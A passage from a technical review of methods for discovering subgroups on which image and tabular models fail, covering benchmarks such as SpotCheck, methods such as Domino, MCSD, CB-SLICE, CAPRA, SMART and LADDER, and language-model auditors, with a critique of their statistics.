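Domino's advantage depended on the kind of failure. For correlations, it did worse than a baseline that sorts examples into correct detections, missed cases, false alarms and correct rejections. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will lack a drain, so a list of missed cases comes close to the failing group. CLIP's training on text may not help Domino find groups. On the trained models with photographs, CLIP did no better than an embedding learned from images alone, although both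 beat the tested model's own embedding by nearly 15 points.

Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of the failure a method has found. If a model fails on all zebras and a method returns only zebras with people, the score is perfect, but the group is narrower than the actual failure. Plumb and colleagues point out that methods that select for errors can also exaggerate how often the model fails. If a model is right on 90% of the zebras with people and a method returns only the other 10%, the model appears to fail on all of them. The error rate inside a discovered group is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate on all images that fit the group's description.

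### SpotCheck and several failures at once

Plumb and colleagues designed SpotCheck to test models whose failures were all known. Each model classifies computer-drawn images by whether they contain a square. The images vary in six to eight features, such as the colour of a circle or the texture of the background. Each planted failure is a group of images that share five to seven feature values, such as "a blue striped square and text on a speckled background". The researchers gave every training image in these groups the wrong label. The resulting models classified about 99% of the other images correctly, but almost none of those in the planted groups.

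They made 100 set-ups with one, two or three failures in each. A discovered group belongs to a failure if at least 80% of its images come from it. The *discovery rate* is the share of failures for which such groups together cover at least 80% of the images. The *false discovery rate* here is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted failure, counted only in set-ups where the method found something. The team then planted failures in the same way in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and lowered both thresholds to 50%. Besides the methods above, they tested Barlow, which divides the images with a decision tree:

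| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Even with the easier thresholds, every method found far fewer failures in real photographs. The false discovery rate is missing for COCO because a model trained on real photographs may have failures that nobody planted, so a group that matches no planted failure isn't necessarily a false discovery.

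When a model had more failures, every method found a smaller share of them and returned more false groups. Much of this happened because the methods merged separate failures into one group. Of the images in the failures that PlaneSpot missed, 57% were in merged groups, and for Domino the figure was 36%. In eight of the ten set-ups with the worst merging, a person could easily see on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map that the failures were separate, so the embedding was usually not the cause. Most earlier tests had used only one failure per model, which probably made the methods look better than they are. Merged groups are also hard to describe, because no single phrase fits all their members.

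Wang and colleagues later ran InfEmbed on a version of SpotCheck with fewer features and reported a discovery rate of 0.91, against 0.85 for PlaneSpot. The difference is smaller than the 0.09 margin of error they give for InfEmbed, and InfEmbed's false discovery rate was about twice PlaneSpot's (0.15 against 0.07). InfEmbed had a clearer lead over Domino on the earlier benchmark, where its average precision-at-10 for rare groups in photographs was 0.65, against 0.40 for Domino.

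### Are planted failures too easy?

Mislabelling a whole group produces an extreme failure. Plumb and colleagues tried milder methods on 50 set-ups. Mislabelling 30% of the images in a group produced the intended failures in only five set-ups, and leaving the group out of training produced them in none. The researchers acknowledge that natural failures may differ from planted ones.

Wrong labels may also make a group easier to find. A model that learns to answer "no" for squares on a speckled background and "yes" for other squares has to distinguish the two, so the difference probably shows up in its own embedding, which PlaneSpot searches. Training on too few examples of a rare disease doesn't force a model to separate it from other cases in the same way. This would fit the results of Eyuboglu and colleagues, who found that the tested models' own embeddings worked badly for finding rare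 groups but much better for correlations, where the model had learned to use the correlated trait.

Researchers can also tune a method's settings when they know which failures were planted. PlaneSpot's discovery rate on a separate set of 20 SpotCheck set-ups was 0.57 when the model's confidence had no weight and 0.95 at the best weight. Spotlight found 88% of failures with a minimum region size of 1% or 2%, but only about half with 0.5% or 4%. An auditor of a real model has no planted failures to tune on, and one setting may not suit both large and small groups.

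Planted failures can also make a method look worse than it is. A trained model may have a natural failure that is bigger than the planted one, but finding it does not count as a success. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also tested methods on simulated predictions, with errors placed at random outside the planted group. Methods often scored higher on these than on trained models, although the simulated gaps were also larger.

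### Measuring coherence directly

The benchmarks judge whether a group is coherent by comparing it with a group somebody has already labelled. Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measure coherence without such labels. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding and count the links that stay inside the group:

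compactness = (number of links within the group) / (number of examples in the group)

Compactness is the number of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to the same group, averaged over all images in the group. In a collection of celebrity portraits, compactness rose every time the researchers narrowed a group, for instance from men to blond men. The variance of the embeddings, a more familiar measure of spread, should have fallen each time but sometimes rose.

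Their algorithm, MCSD, looks for a group that is both compact and badly predicted. It gives each example a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ × lossᵢ + λ × Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

where *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if example *j* is among the nearest neighbours of *i* and 0 otherwise. The user sets λ, the importance of compactness, and the largest share of the data that the group may contain. To find another group, the user removes the first and runs the search again.

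On 886 set-ups from the benchmark that grew out of Domino, the average precision-at-10 was:

| Method | Correlations | Rare groups | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |

PlaneSpot came last here, after coming first on SpotCheck. An auditor can't choose a method by its published score alone, because the ranking depends on how the researchers made the failures and on the kind of image. MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence in its favour because MCSD maximises compactness, so the precision scores are a fairer comparison.

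MCSD needs only the loss, so it also works for models that aren't classifiers. Yu and colleagues tried it on a model that detects objects in street scenes. Both groups it returned contained only pictures taken at night. The score for detecting pedestrians was 53.8% in the group and 71.4% overall, and the score for traffic lights was 57.3% in the group and 69.2% overall. On chest X-rays of sick patients, the example images from the group were all frontal views. The model was right on 31.5% of the group, compared with 45.5% of all sick patients. But the search selected these images partly for their high loss, so accuracy on all frontal views could be much higher.

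### Whose explanation is it?

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, which has no access to the reasons for the tested model's mistakes. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that explanations from such auxiliary models can be wrong or biased. In one of their examples, Domino's description of a group of misclassified women's faces included the word "man". The same objection applies to methods that ask a language model to propose the failures.

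CB-SLICE works on a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts traits that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then chooses a class using only those predictions. This lets users change one trait and see how the answer changes. Among the examples the model got wrong, CB-SLICE finds the traits that change the answer most when altered. It then clusters these examples by the model's scores for those traits. To describe a cluster, it alters each trait again and lists the ones that most affect whether an example belongs to the cluster.

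One test used photographs of birds in which land birds usually appear on land and water birds on water. The model correctly classified about 80% of the land birds on water, the group it was expected to fail on. In one group that it did get wrong, CB-SLICE traced the errors to the model misclassifying the birds as medium-sized. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the mistaken size and the water background together led the model to classify these land birds as water birds. Describing the group as "land bird on water" would have been accurate but would not have fully explained the errors.

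Sometimes the model predicts all the listed traits correctly and still gets the class wrong. This usually means that combination of traits was rare in training, as blond men were in the celebrity portraits, so a developer would know to collect more examples of it.

On the bird photographs, with the model trained one way, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 of 0.83 and Domino 0.62. On pictures of cats and dogs, with the model trained another way, an older method called GEORGE did about as well as CB-SLICE (0.83 and 0.82). The comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE, because the list of traits included the ones behind the planted failures, such as the background. CB-SLICE needs this special kind of model and a complete list of traits, with labels for training, so somebody still has to think of the columns.

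### Predicting the missing columns

Hospitals often know which columns they want but haven't recorded them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which predicts the missing columns from the image. Separate predictors might estimate the patient's age band and the image quality, for example. An auditor can then compare the model's errors across the predicted groups, which already have names.

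The predictors make mistakes, so CAPRA corrects their probabilities using a small set of images with known values. It first adjusts for overconfidence, then takes a weighted average of the adjusted probability and the share of times that answer was right. Suppose that after the first step a predictor gives a 90% probability that a picture is of good quality, but only 70% of the pictures it called good really were. If the 70% gets a weight of 0.2, the corrected probability is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86. CAPRA then gives most weight to columns that it can predict reliably and that show a large gap in performance. On photographs of the retina, most of the benefit came from having true values for 2% to 5% of the images.

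Li and colleagues checked how well different groupings matched the recorded column with the largest performance gap:

| Images | CAPRA | Clusters of image embeddings | ExMap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 83.3% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Skin lesions | 81.7% | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 72.2% | 84.2% |

ExMap clusters heat maps of the parts of each image that influenced the model. CAPRA's lead on the first two datasets is unsurprising, because it had learned to predict the columns used for scoring, while the other methods had to find them unaided. On chest X-rays, CAPRA came last. The model's performance there differed by 63.1 points between ExMap's groups and by 22.5 points between CAPRA's. Li and colleagues count the smaller gap as better, and it is closer to the 6.3-point gap between the true groups, but an auditor looking for unknown failures would want to examine the larger gap.

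CAPRA is useful when a hospital has a good list of traits that might be linked to the model's failures but poor patient records. It can't name a group that depends on a trait outside the list, and a patient's predicted age or sex may be wrong.

### What an embedding leaves out

No clustering method can group the failing images if the embedding scatters them among the others, so the choice of embedding can matter as much as the choice of method. Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues replaced its CLIP embedding with the tested model's own. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, so it probably represents photographs better than SpotCheck's drawings of squares.

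Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, make the more basic objection that an embedding hides failures caused by the image differences it suppresses. Training makes a network ignore differences that don't affect the diagnosis, such as the sharpness or noise of a particular scanner, but these differences can cause errors on images from another hospital.

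Their alternative does not use the network. A *Fourier transform* breaks an image into patterns from coarse to fine, and the team averages the strength of the patterns at each level of fineness to get a curve for each X-ray. A blurred image has little strength at the fine end, while a noisy one has more. The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation of their curves, so it depends on the shape of the curves and not on their overall strength.

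The team trained a separate model for each of three lung conditions on about 39,000 X-rays from one collection and tested the models on images from four collections. For each condition, they divided 1,698 to 2,978 test images into two to ten clusters and measured how much the AUC varied between clusters. They compared this with the variation between random groups that had the same sizes and the same proportions of sick patients. For every condition and every number of clusters, the AUC varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, in some cases nearly twice as much.

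The clusters are therefore related to the model's errors, but even in the best cases chance alone would have produced about half the variation. Beating random groups doesn't show that an embedding would have missed these failures. The groups are also hard to name. Halimi and colleagues could not readily explain the differences by visible features of the images or by patient demographics, so a doctor would struggle to recognise a patient at risk.

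A 2025 study by Bissoto and colleagues provides some evidence that embeddings keep more information than this argument suggests. They added artificial hospital tags to chest X-rays so that the tags tended to appear with disease. A version of Domino using ordinary CLIP found groups that reflected the resulting gap, without any labels for the tags. On unaltered X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, compared with about 90% for most groups, and a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images did no better. CLIP had not been trained to diagnose chest X-rays, so there was no particular reason for its embeddings to leave out a hospital tag. But a tag is a visible object, so the experiment doesn't show whether CLIP also preserves faint differences in noise or sharpness.

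Large gaps can be misleading here too. In the same study, one group of skin lesions had only 5% accuracy. It contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. The method clusters images partly by the model's predictions. When a disease is rare, collecting the images that a model classifies as malignant can alone produce a group like this.

A small failing group may not form a cluster. Plumb and colleagues looked at maps of real photo collections and found that some known failures appeared only as scattered outliers, which standard clustering would probably miss. An auditor can try several embeddings and settings to improve the odds of finding such a group, but each run returns more groups to describe and test on new data.

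## Can a language model write the hypotheses from the context of a dataset?

In 2024, Rauba and colleagues proposed having a language model, instead of experts, suggest groups on which another model is likely to fail. The language model reads a description of a dataset and writes down the groups, and a program then tests each one on the data. They call this *context-aware testing*. Their system, SMART, works on tables, and they mostly ran it with GPT-4, then a leading language model.

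### Why not search everything?

Rauba and colleagues call ordinary search "data-only" because it uses the values in a table but not the meaning of its columns. If a table of prostate cancer patients has columns for eye colour and patient number, the search treats them just like age. A search that examines thousands of slices will find some with poor performance by chance, and correcting for that many tests makes real failures hard to detect. Even a statistically significant gap may be useless to a doctor, for instance if it depends on a combination of eye colour and height.

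Their remedy is to use context to choose a few slices and test only those. Context can be the column names, a sentence about the task or a requirement from the user. The null hypothesis of each test is that the model's average loss in the slice equals its average loss over all the data. A failure counts as meaningful if it is statistically significant and matters in practice.

The arithmetic supports them up to a point. A table with ten columns and four values in each has 8,440 slices with one, two or three conditions. If a model did equally well on all of them, uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would raise about 420 false alarms, while ten hypotheses would raise half a false alarm on average. Now suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients, and the model's true error rate is 18% in one group and 8.6% outside it. After a Bonferroni correction, the chance of detecting the gap is roughly:

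| Number of tests | Group of 90 patients | Group of 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 96% |
| 8,440 | 13% | 65% |

But these figures assume that the failing group is among the ten hypotheses. To do better than the full search, the language model would have to name the smaller group at least 23% of the time and the larger one at least 67% of the time. The Bonferroni correction also understates what a full search can detect, since the search could instead use a correction that allows for overlapping slices, or test only a few leads on a holdout set. So a short list helps only if it includes the failing group often enough, which experiments have to measure.

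### From a suspicion to a verdict

SMART can begin with a feasibility check, which uses the language model to assess whether the columns could plausibly be related to the outcome. If the result is no, SMART stops and reports no groups.

In SMART, a language model writes the hypotheses from a prompt that contains a description of the dataset, the names of the columns and their values. SMART can also add a summary of the training cases that the tested model got right and wrong. The language model has to predict which groups the tested model will do worse on than average, and give a justification for each. One example uses student records from the Open University in Britain, where the task is to predict who will fail or withdraw from a course. The language model predicted worse performance on students with disabilities, students from poorer areas, those with less education, those repeating the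 course, and those in "certain regions". It justified the first group on the grounds that disabled students may need support that the data don't record.

*Operationalisation* turns each hypothesis into a rule, and SMART has two ways of doing it. In one, the language model writes the whole rule. In the student data, it turned "certain regions" into "North Region or Wales" without explaining why it chose those two. For poorer areas, it wrote "0-30%", which doesn't occur in the column because the values are divided into steps of ten. SMART's repair step sends a rule that matches nobody back to the language model for correction.

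The other way is to have the language model name only the columns. A *decision tree*, which repeatedly splits data in two, then looks for the cut-off that best separates the tested model's errors from its correct predictions. Given the column "age", it might return "82.32 or over".

SMART then tests the hypotheses, a step Rauba and colleagues call *self-falsification*. It measures the tested model's accuracy in each group, compares it with the overall accuracy and calculates a p-value, which the user can correct for the number of hypotheses. In the experiments, SMART kept the groups with the most statistically significant differences. Finally, it writes a report of the hypotheses, the reasons for them and the results.

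Three hypotheses that a language model wrote for a healthcare dataset serve as examples. "Comorbidities" are other illnesses the patient has at the same time, and "conservative management" can mean watching a cancer instead of treating it aggressively.

| The model underperforms on ... | Justification | Rule | Accuracy gap | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly patients | Illnesses that come with age may complicate their cases | Age 72 or over | 0.194 | 0.000 | Supported |
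| Patients with multiple comorbidities | Illnesses may interact in ways that are hard to predict | Two or more comorbidities | 0.027 | 0.900 | Not supported |
| Patients under conservative management | Doctors may choose it for complex or less predictable cases | Conservative management recorded | 0.200 | 0.000 | Supported |

The second row shows the value of testing, since its justification sounds as good as the other two but the hypothesis was not supported. The name "falsification" comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. SMART instead tries to refute the opposite claim, that the group is no different from average. A hypothesis marked "not supported" may still be true, because a group that is too small will fail this test even if the model does badly on it.

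That may have happened here. With the standard-error formula used for the hospital's older patients, a gap of 2.7 points gives a p-value of 0.9 only if the standard error is about 21 points, which would mean a group of roughly five patients. This is only a guess, because the table doesn't give group sizes and SMART may have used a different test. If the guess is right, the row is no evidence about patients with several illnesses.

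### Worse, or only different?

The gaps in the table are absolute values and the test is two-sided, so a model that was 19 points *more* accurate on elderly patients would produce the same numbers and the same test result. A group can be 20 points above average only if the average is 80% or lower, which is true of many medical models. Readers therefore have to check the accuracy inside and outside the group before calling it a failure. An example report from Rauba and colleagues lists one group as a weakness in its written advice, although the model was more accurate on that group than average.

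The decision tree receives the column "age", not the word "elderly", so it can return a group of young patients. The justification for suspecting the elderly would then not apply to the group it found. The hypotheses can also cover opposite ends of the same variable. The ten that GPT-4 wrote for prostate cancer patients included both high and low Gleason scores (a measure of how aggressive the cancer looks), as well as stage 1 and stage 4. A list like that in effect only identifies which columns to examine, and the groups within them still have to be found from the data.

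*CliMB* (Saveliev, 2024), from the same Cambridge laboratory, presents an assistant that lets doctors build predictive models by conversation and includes a later version of SMART. When the decision tree finds a group with fewer errors than everyone else, the CliMB code reverses the conditions to get the group with more errors. This works for one column, because the opposite of "over 70" is "70 or under", but it goes wrong for two. The patients who are not "over 70 with a high Gleason score" include old people with low scores and young people with high ones, but reversing both conditions leaves only young people with low scores. The code then recalculates the statistics for this group, so the numbers are right for the rule it reports, but the tree never identified that group as having more errors.

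### Random columns and silly questions

Rauba and colleagues tested their claim about false alarms by adding random columns, some yes/no and others with four categories, to five tables on loans, breast cancer, diabetes, criminal reoffending and student results. They compared SMART with five search tools (SliceFinder, SliceLine, DivExplorer, Autostrat and Pysubgroup) and counted how many of the conditions in the returned slices used a random column. The search tools' slices contained many such conditions, and more as the team added columns, while SMART consistently avoided them.

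A more extreme version used entirely random data. The task was to predict loan defaults from the number of runs a person had been on, their taste in music, the annual rainfall, a favourite colour and a season. Over 50 repetitions, SliceFinder, DivExplorer and Pysubgroup always returned 20 groups, the most they were allowed. Autostrat always returned one, and SMART always returned none.

SMART avoided these real false alarms, but it could do so without looking at the data, because the column names suggested that the columns were irrelevant. A random column called "income" would be a harder test, since a language model would be likely to propose it and only the statistical test could rule it out. Relying on names can also lead the model to dismiss connections that matter. Rauba and colleagues give rainfall and loan default as an example of a connection that the language model first proposes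 and then drops when told to be critical, but rainfall might matter a good deal for loans to farmers.

The search tools SliceLine and DivExplorer were also easy to beat here because they don't correct for multiple testing. A holdout check would have removed many of their random groups too, so the experiment is better evidence against searching without a check than for using a language model.

### The largest gap in the prostate data

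The main comparison used a 12-column table of records of prostate cancer patients in the UK. Each method searched training data for groups, and Rauba and colleagues then measured the accuracy gap of its top group on separate test data, averaging over five random splits. They did this for several kinds of model, including logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Because some search tools can't handle continuous numbers well, they repeated the experiment with age, comorbidities and the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood marker) each divided into ten ranges, while SMART kept the original numbers.

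| Method | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Logistic regression, with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| SliceLine | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Autostrat | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Pysubgroup | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SMART without falsification | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| DivExplorer | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| SliceFinder | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SMART found the largest gap every time. The gaps were measured on test data, so luck in choosing the group can't explain them. A gap of 0.37 is also very likely to be a real weakness, because a group can be 37 points above average only if the average is 63% or less.

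It's much less clear that this result is due to the language model. Without falsification, SMART scored 0.17 under logistic regression, worse than three of the search tools. Rauba and colleagues take the increase to 0.37 with falsification as evidence for that step. But the two versions also differ in where the cut-offs come from: the language model writes them in the version without falsification, and the decision tree finds them in the version with it. The tree looks for the largest difference in accuracy, which is what the comparison measures, so some or most of the improvement could come from the tree.

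The results with ranges also show that the treatment of numerical columns matters at least as much here as the use of context. Dividing three columns into ranges cut SliceLine's gap from 0.26 to 0.09, a bigger change than the difference between SliceLine and SMART.

Changing the language model gave similar results. In a separate set of runs with logistic regression, the older and weaker GPT-3.5 reached 0.23 without falsification, while GPT-4 reached 0.10. With the full procedure, GPT-3.5 reached 0.34 and GPT-4 reached 0.40. If the quality of the guesses were driving the result, GPT-4 should have been ahead even without falsification. Rauba and colleagues suggest that the two models did about equally well because the number of plausible hypotheses about a table like this one is limited.

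That is surely right, and it weakens the case for needing a language model. A table with 12 columns has only 78 sets of one or two columns (12 single columns and 66 pairs). The CliMB code for the decision-tree version is set to request 30 hypotheses by default, each with one or two columns. A computer could easily run the same tree on all 78 sets. Comparing SMART with that simple search would show what the language model adds, but none of the methods compared with it in the experiment searches this way. FairTree is similar, because it checks every column for a cut-off, but it appeared only in 2026.

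Group size also matters when interpreting these numbers, since a top group can have a huge gap just because it is tiny. SliceLine lowers the score of small slices and SliceFinder favors large ones, so comparing methods by their largest gap puts both at a disadvantage.

### Counting significant groups

Rauba and colleagues also let each method return up to ten groups and counted how many differed significantly from average on new data. On British test patients, SMART averaged 9.5 such groups, SliceFinder 3.9, DivExplorer 2.0 and SliceLine 1.4. But some of the tools return only one or two groups, so the count partly measures how many groups each tool returns.

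When the test moved to American patients, the version without falsification averaged 9.2 groups and full SMART averaged 8.9. After a Bonferroni correction, both averaged 8.4. The version without falsification was never given the errors on British patients. This fits the idea that general medical knowledge carries over to a new country better than cut-offs fitted to the old one. SMART had some help, because the researchers told it about the change of country and asked it to revise its hypotheses. The search tools cannot take in such information.

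SMART's ability to take instructions is useful in any case. When it was asked for groups defined partly by age, an average of 9.7 of its ten groups were defined that way. An auditor could do the same with a search by filtering its results, but a doctor who doesn't program may well prefer to ask in words. Generating a hundred hypotheses with GPT-4 cost less than half a dollar.

### Are the guesses any good?

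To count missed failures, Rauba and colleagues needed a model whose failures they knew. They simulated data for predicting whether people reoffend, with columns for gender, race, age, income and education. They trained a model and then spoiled it for one, two or three out of five groups by replacing some of its predictions with random ones. The table shows the average share of spoiled groups that each method missed over 20 runs:

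| Method | One group spoiled | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0% | 5% | 38% |
| DivExplorer | 5% | 40% | 72% |
| SliceLine | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Pysubgroup | 65% | 75% | 68% |
| Autostrat | 75% | 88% | 92% |

With one spoiled group, SMART and DivExplorer differed by one run out of 20. SMART had a much clearer lead with two or three spoiled groups, but it still missed more than a third of the groups in the hardest case.

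A person would suspect every column in this table, and five hypotheses are enough to cover all five columns, so the language model can hardly miss a failing group. The experiment shows that SMART can identify failing groups once it has the right columns. To learn whether a language model guesses well, researchers would need a table with dozens or hundreds of columns and failures that aren't obvious, such as the hip-fracture model's poor performance on cases of Paget's disease.

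In another experiment, SMART found smaller gaps when the team replaced the column names in two prostate cancer datasets with labels such as "feature_4". The language model fell back on guesses, for example that if a feature is gender, the tested model may do worse for one gender because of bias in society. Rauba and colleagues reply that people need meaningful names too, and that nearly all tables have them. That's reasonable, but a hospital whose columns are internal codes would have to translate them first.

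Tests on familiar datasets may also overstate the language model's ability. COMPAS, one of the five tables in the test with random columns, is famous because journalists reported racial bias in its predictions. A language model's web training data probably includes discussion of this bias. The model could then repeat a known failure without working it out, which would not help with a hospital's private data.

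GPT-3.5 often justified its hypotheses by explaining why a group of patients would *die* more often, even though the prompt explicitly asked for gaps in the tested model's performance and not in outcomes. Stage 4 prostate cancer, for example, is very dangerous, but that may make the outcome easier to predict. GPT-4's reasons were more often about prediction, such as a possible lack of data on younger men. Smaller open models named many of the same columns as GPT-4, with an overlap of 40% to 80%.

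### Which patients test the hypothesis?

SMART can produce a proper test or only a lead, depending on whether the person running it lets the errors shape the hypothesis.

When the language model is given a summary of the tested model's mistakes, those mistakes come from the training data, which the decision tree also uses to find its cut-offs. Rauba and colleagues are less consistent about which data they use for falsification. In one place they define the groups on training data, and in another they describe testing on a validation set. For the prostate comparison, they clearly scored the finished groups on separate test data.

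In the CliMB code, the program calculates the p-value on the same patients the tree used to choose the cut-off. This undoes much of the benefit of a short list. If a numerical column has nothing to do with the errors, the best cut-off between its 10th and 90th percentiles will still give a p-value below 0.05 more than 40% of the time in a large sample. SMART would count this as one hypothesis, although the tree has compared hundreds of cut-offs, so correcting for ten hypotheses doesn't account for those comparisons.

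The code also keeps hypotheses that fail its significance test. It sorts the groups by the size of the gap and returns up to ten, whether or not they are significant. The program used in the 2024 experiments may have been different, because Rauba and colleagues describe choosing groups by significance.

The tool that doctors use in CliMB is simpler. It sets aside 20% of the data, shows the language model the column names and values from the other 80%, and asks for five hypotheses with complete rules. It never shows the language model the errors, and it measures each group on both parts of the data. According to the documentation, CliMB supports the report only without self-falsification, the step that the method's inventors credit with most of its success. But the tool tests its hypotheses more fairly, because nobody has fitted the cut-offs to the errors.

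It skips the feasibility check, and by default it repairs a rule that matches nobody only if that rule comes first. It would therefore have left the impossible "0-30%" from the student example, which came second, uncorrected. It also splits the data itself, although the model it tests is already trained. If the developers used a different split, some of the "test" patients will have been in the model's training data, and the model's error rates on them will look too low.

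An auditor who wants to use a language model to propose properties and a tree to find cut-offs needs three sets of patients. Repantis and colleagues require that any errors used to propose properties come from outside both the discovery set and the holdout set. For SMART, that would mean showing the language model errors from the first set, using the tree to find cut-offs in the second, and calculating the final gaps and p-values in the third. A rare group may have too few patients to split three ways, and it would then be better to have the language model write the whole rule and use all the patients to test it.

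### What stronger language models have added

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer studies use language models for more of the auditing. The studies described here test some of SMART's assumptions, but none repeats its experiments.

*Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (2026) uses two language-model agents to plan an audit of a model that detects bowel cancer in younger adults. One reads the clinical literature and names the populations at higher risk. The other uses this to recommend which patient traits to check and which fairness measures to apply, with a reason for each. The study compares the agents' answers with statements based on expert judgement. This is a sensible first test, but it measures only agreement with experts. It can't show whether the cancer model fails on the groups the agents name, or whether the agents would name a group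 the experts missed.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much more freedom. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, using 25 columns of data from a large clinical trial, and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or number of hours since the stroke. The subgroups held 6% to 13% of patients, and a prediction for them that should have been 50% would be 27%.

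GPT-6 Astra could interpret the columns and get each model's predictions for any patients it made up, but it had no outcome data and was not told that the models had flaws. It therefore had to look for predictions that made no medical sense, whereas SMART compares predictions with real patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A hand-written script that used no language model found all 24 flaws, but it had an easier job because its authors knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of risk factors.

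The auditor found flaws easily, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60% failed the test Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures were real steps in the model's predictions that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. So a stronger language model can still fill a report with things that don't matter, which Rauba and colleagues had hoped context would prevent.

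Liu and Yang also looked at 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra had read out of the unflawed models, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. These are claims about patients and not about failures, but they come close to measuring how good a language model's suspicions are before and after a check:

| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held after passing a check on earlier patients |
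|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 33% |
| Statistical scan of the earlier patients | 28% | 30% |
| Random pairs of columns | 6% | not given here |

The scan's first figure benefits from a shorter list that held only its strongest candidates. After the check on data, the two sources were about equally reliable. That check accounts for most of the improvement in the language model's list, as it may have in SMART.

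Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built POPPER to make the check more demanding. Its language-model agents take a hypothesis in plain words, work out what else should be true if it is right, and design experiments that could prove it wrong. The system combines the evidence as it arrives while limiting the risk of a false positive. Applied to SMART's first example, such a system could test the reason as well as the group, which a p-value for "age 72 or over" can't do. If elderly patients are harder to predict because of their other illnesses, the gap between old and young patients should shrink when the auditor compares those with the same number of illnesses.

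## How are failure hypotheses written and checked for images and for language models?

SMART can test "patients aged 72 or over" because the table has a column for age. Photographs have no such column for "bicycles partly hidden by people", so someone has to decide which bicycles belong to that group before counting the errors in it. With thousands of photographs, researchers usually use another AI model to decide, and its mistakes affect the measured gap.

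### How sorting mistakes distort a gap

Suppose a detector misses 40% of partly hidden bicycles and 10% of the others, a gap of 30 points. A second model sorts 10,000 bicycles, 200 of which are partly hidden, and classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It puts 190 of the 200 in the partly hidden group, along with 490 fully visible bicycles. Only 28% of the bicycles in that group are actually partly hidden, so the measured gap shrinks to about 8 points.

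If the sorting mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's mistakes, the general rule is:

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true gap

Here *a* is the share of items placed in the group that belong there, and *b* is the share of items left out of the group that belong outside it. Rare groups are affected most, because even a small error rate among the many items outside the group produces errors that far outnumber the few real members. An auditor can estimate *a* and *b* by checking random samples from inside and outside the group by hand.

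Sorting mistakes can also create a gap. For instance, both models may make more errors on blurry photographs. If the second model tends to label blurry bicycles "partly hidden", the group will include many bicycles that the detector misses because of the blur. The group will then look like a failure even if hiding part of a bicycle has no effect on the detector.

### LADDER looks for what the failures lack

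Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, get their hypotheses from text about similar images, such as radiology reports. For a model that detects collapsed lungs, the method works like this:

1. LADDER converts the tested model's embeddings to match those of a CLIP-like model for chest X-rays, so that it can compare images with sentences.
2. Among patients with a collapsed lung, it subtracts the average embedding of the missed cases from that of the detected cases. The result points towards whatever the detected cases have and the missed ones lack.
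3. It picks the 100 sentences from a collection of reports that best match this difference.
4. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads the sentences without seeing any images and lists traits that the tested model may rely on. It also writes five sentences describing each trait.
5. LADDER scores every image by its similarity to those five sentences. Images below a cut-off count as lacking the trait, and they form a failure subgroup if their error rate is at least 10 points above the rate for all collapsed lungs.

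The team ran this on the public X-ray collection in which Oakden-Rayner had found the chest-drain problem. The prompt didn't mention drains, but several of the retrieved sentences did, and GPT-4o proposed drains as a shortcut. The model detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in the X-rays that LADDER sorted as having a drain, and 31% in those it sorted as having none.

The 31% is probably too low. LADDER sorts images using the tested model's own embeddings, and it found the trait by comparing the embeddings of detected and missed cases, so a missed case is likely to score low on "chest drain" even if the patient has one. When Ghosh and colleagues used separate labels for drains, the same kind of model scored 60.3% on patients without one. The two figures may come from different patients or cut-offs, but sorting mistakes of this kind would produce such a difference.

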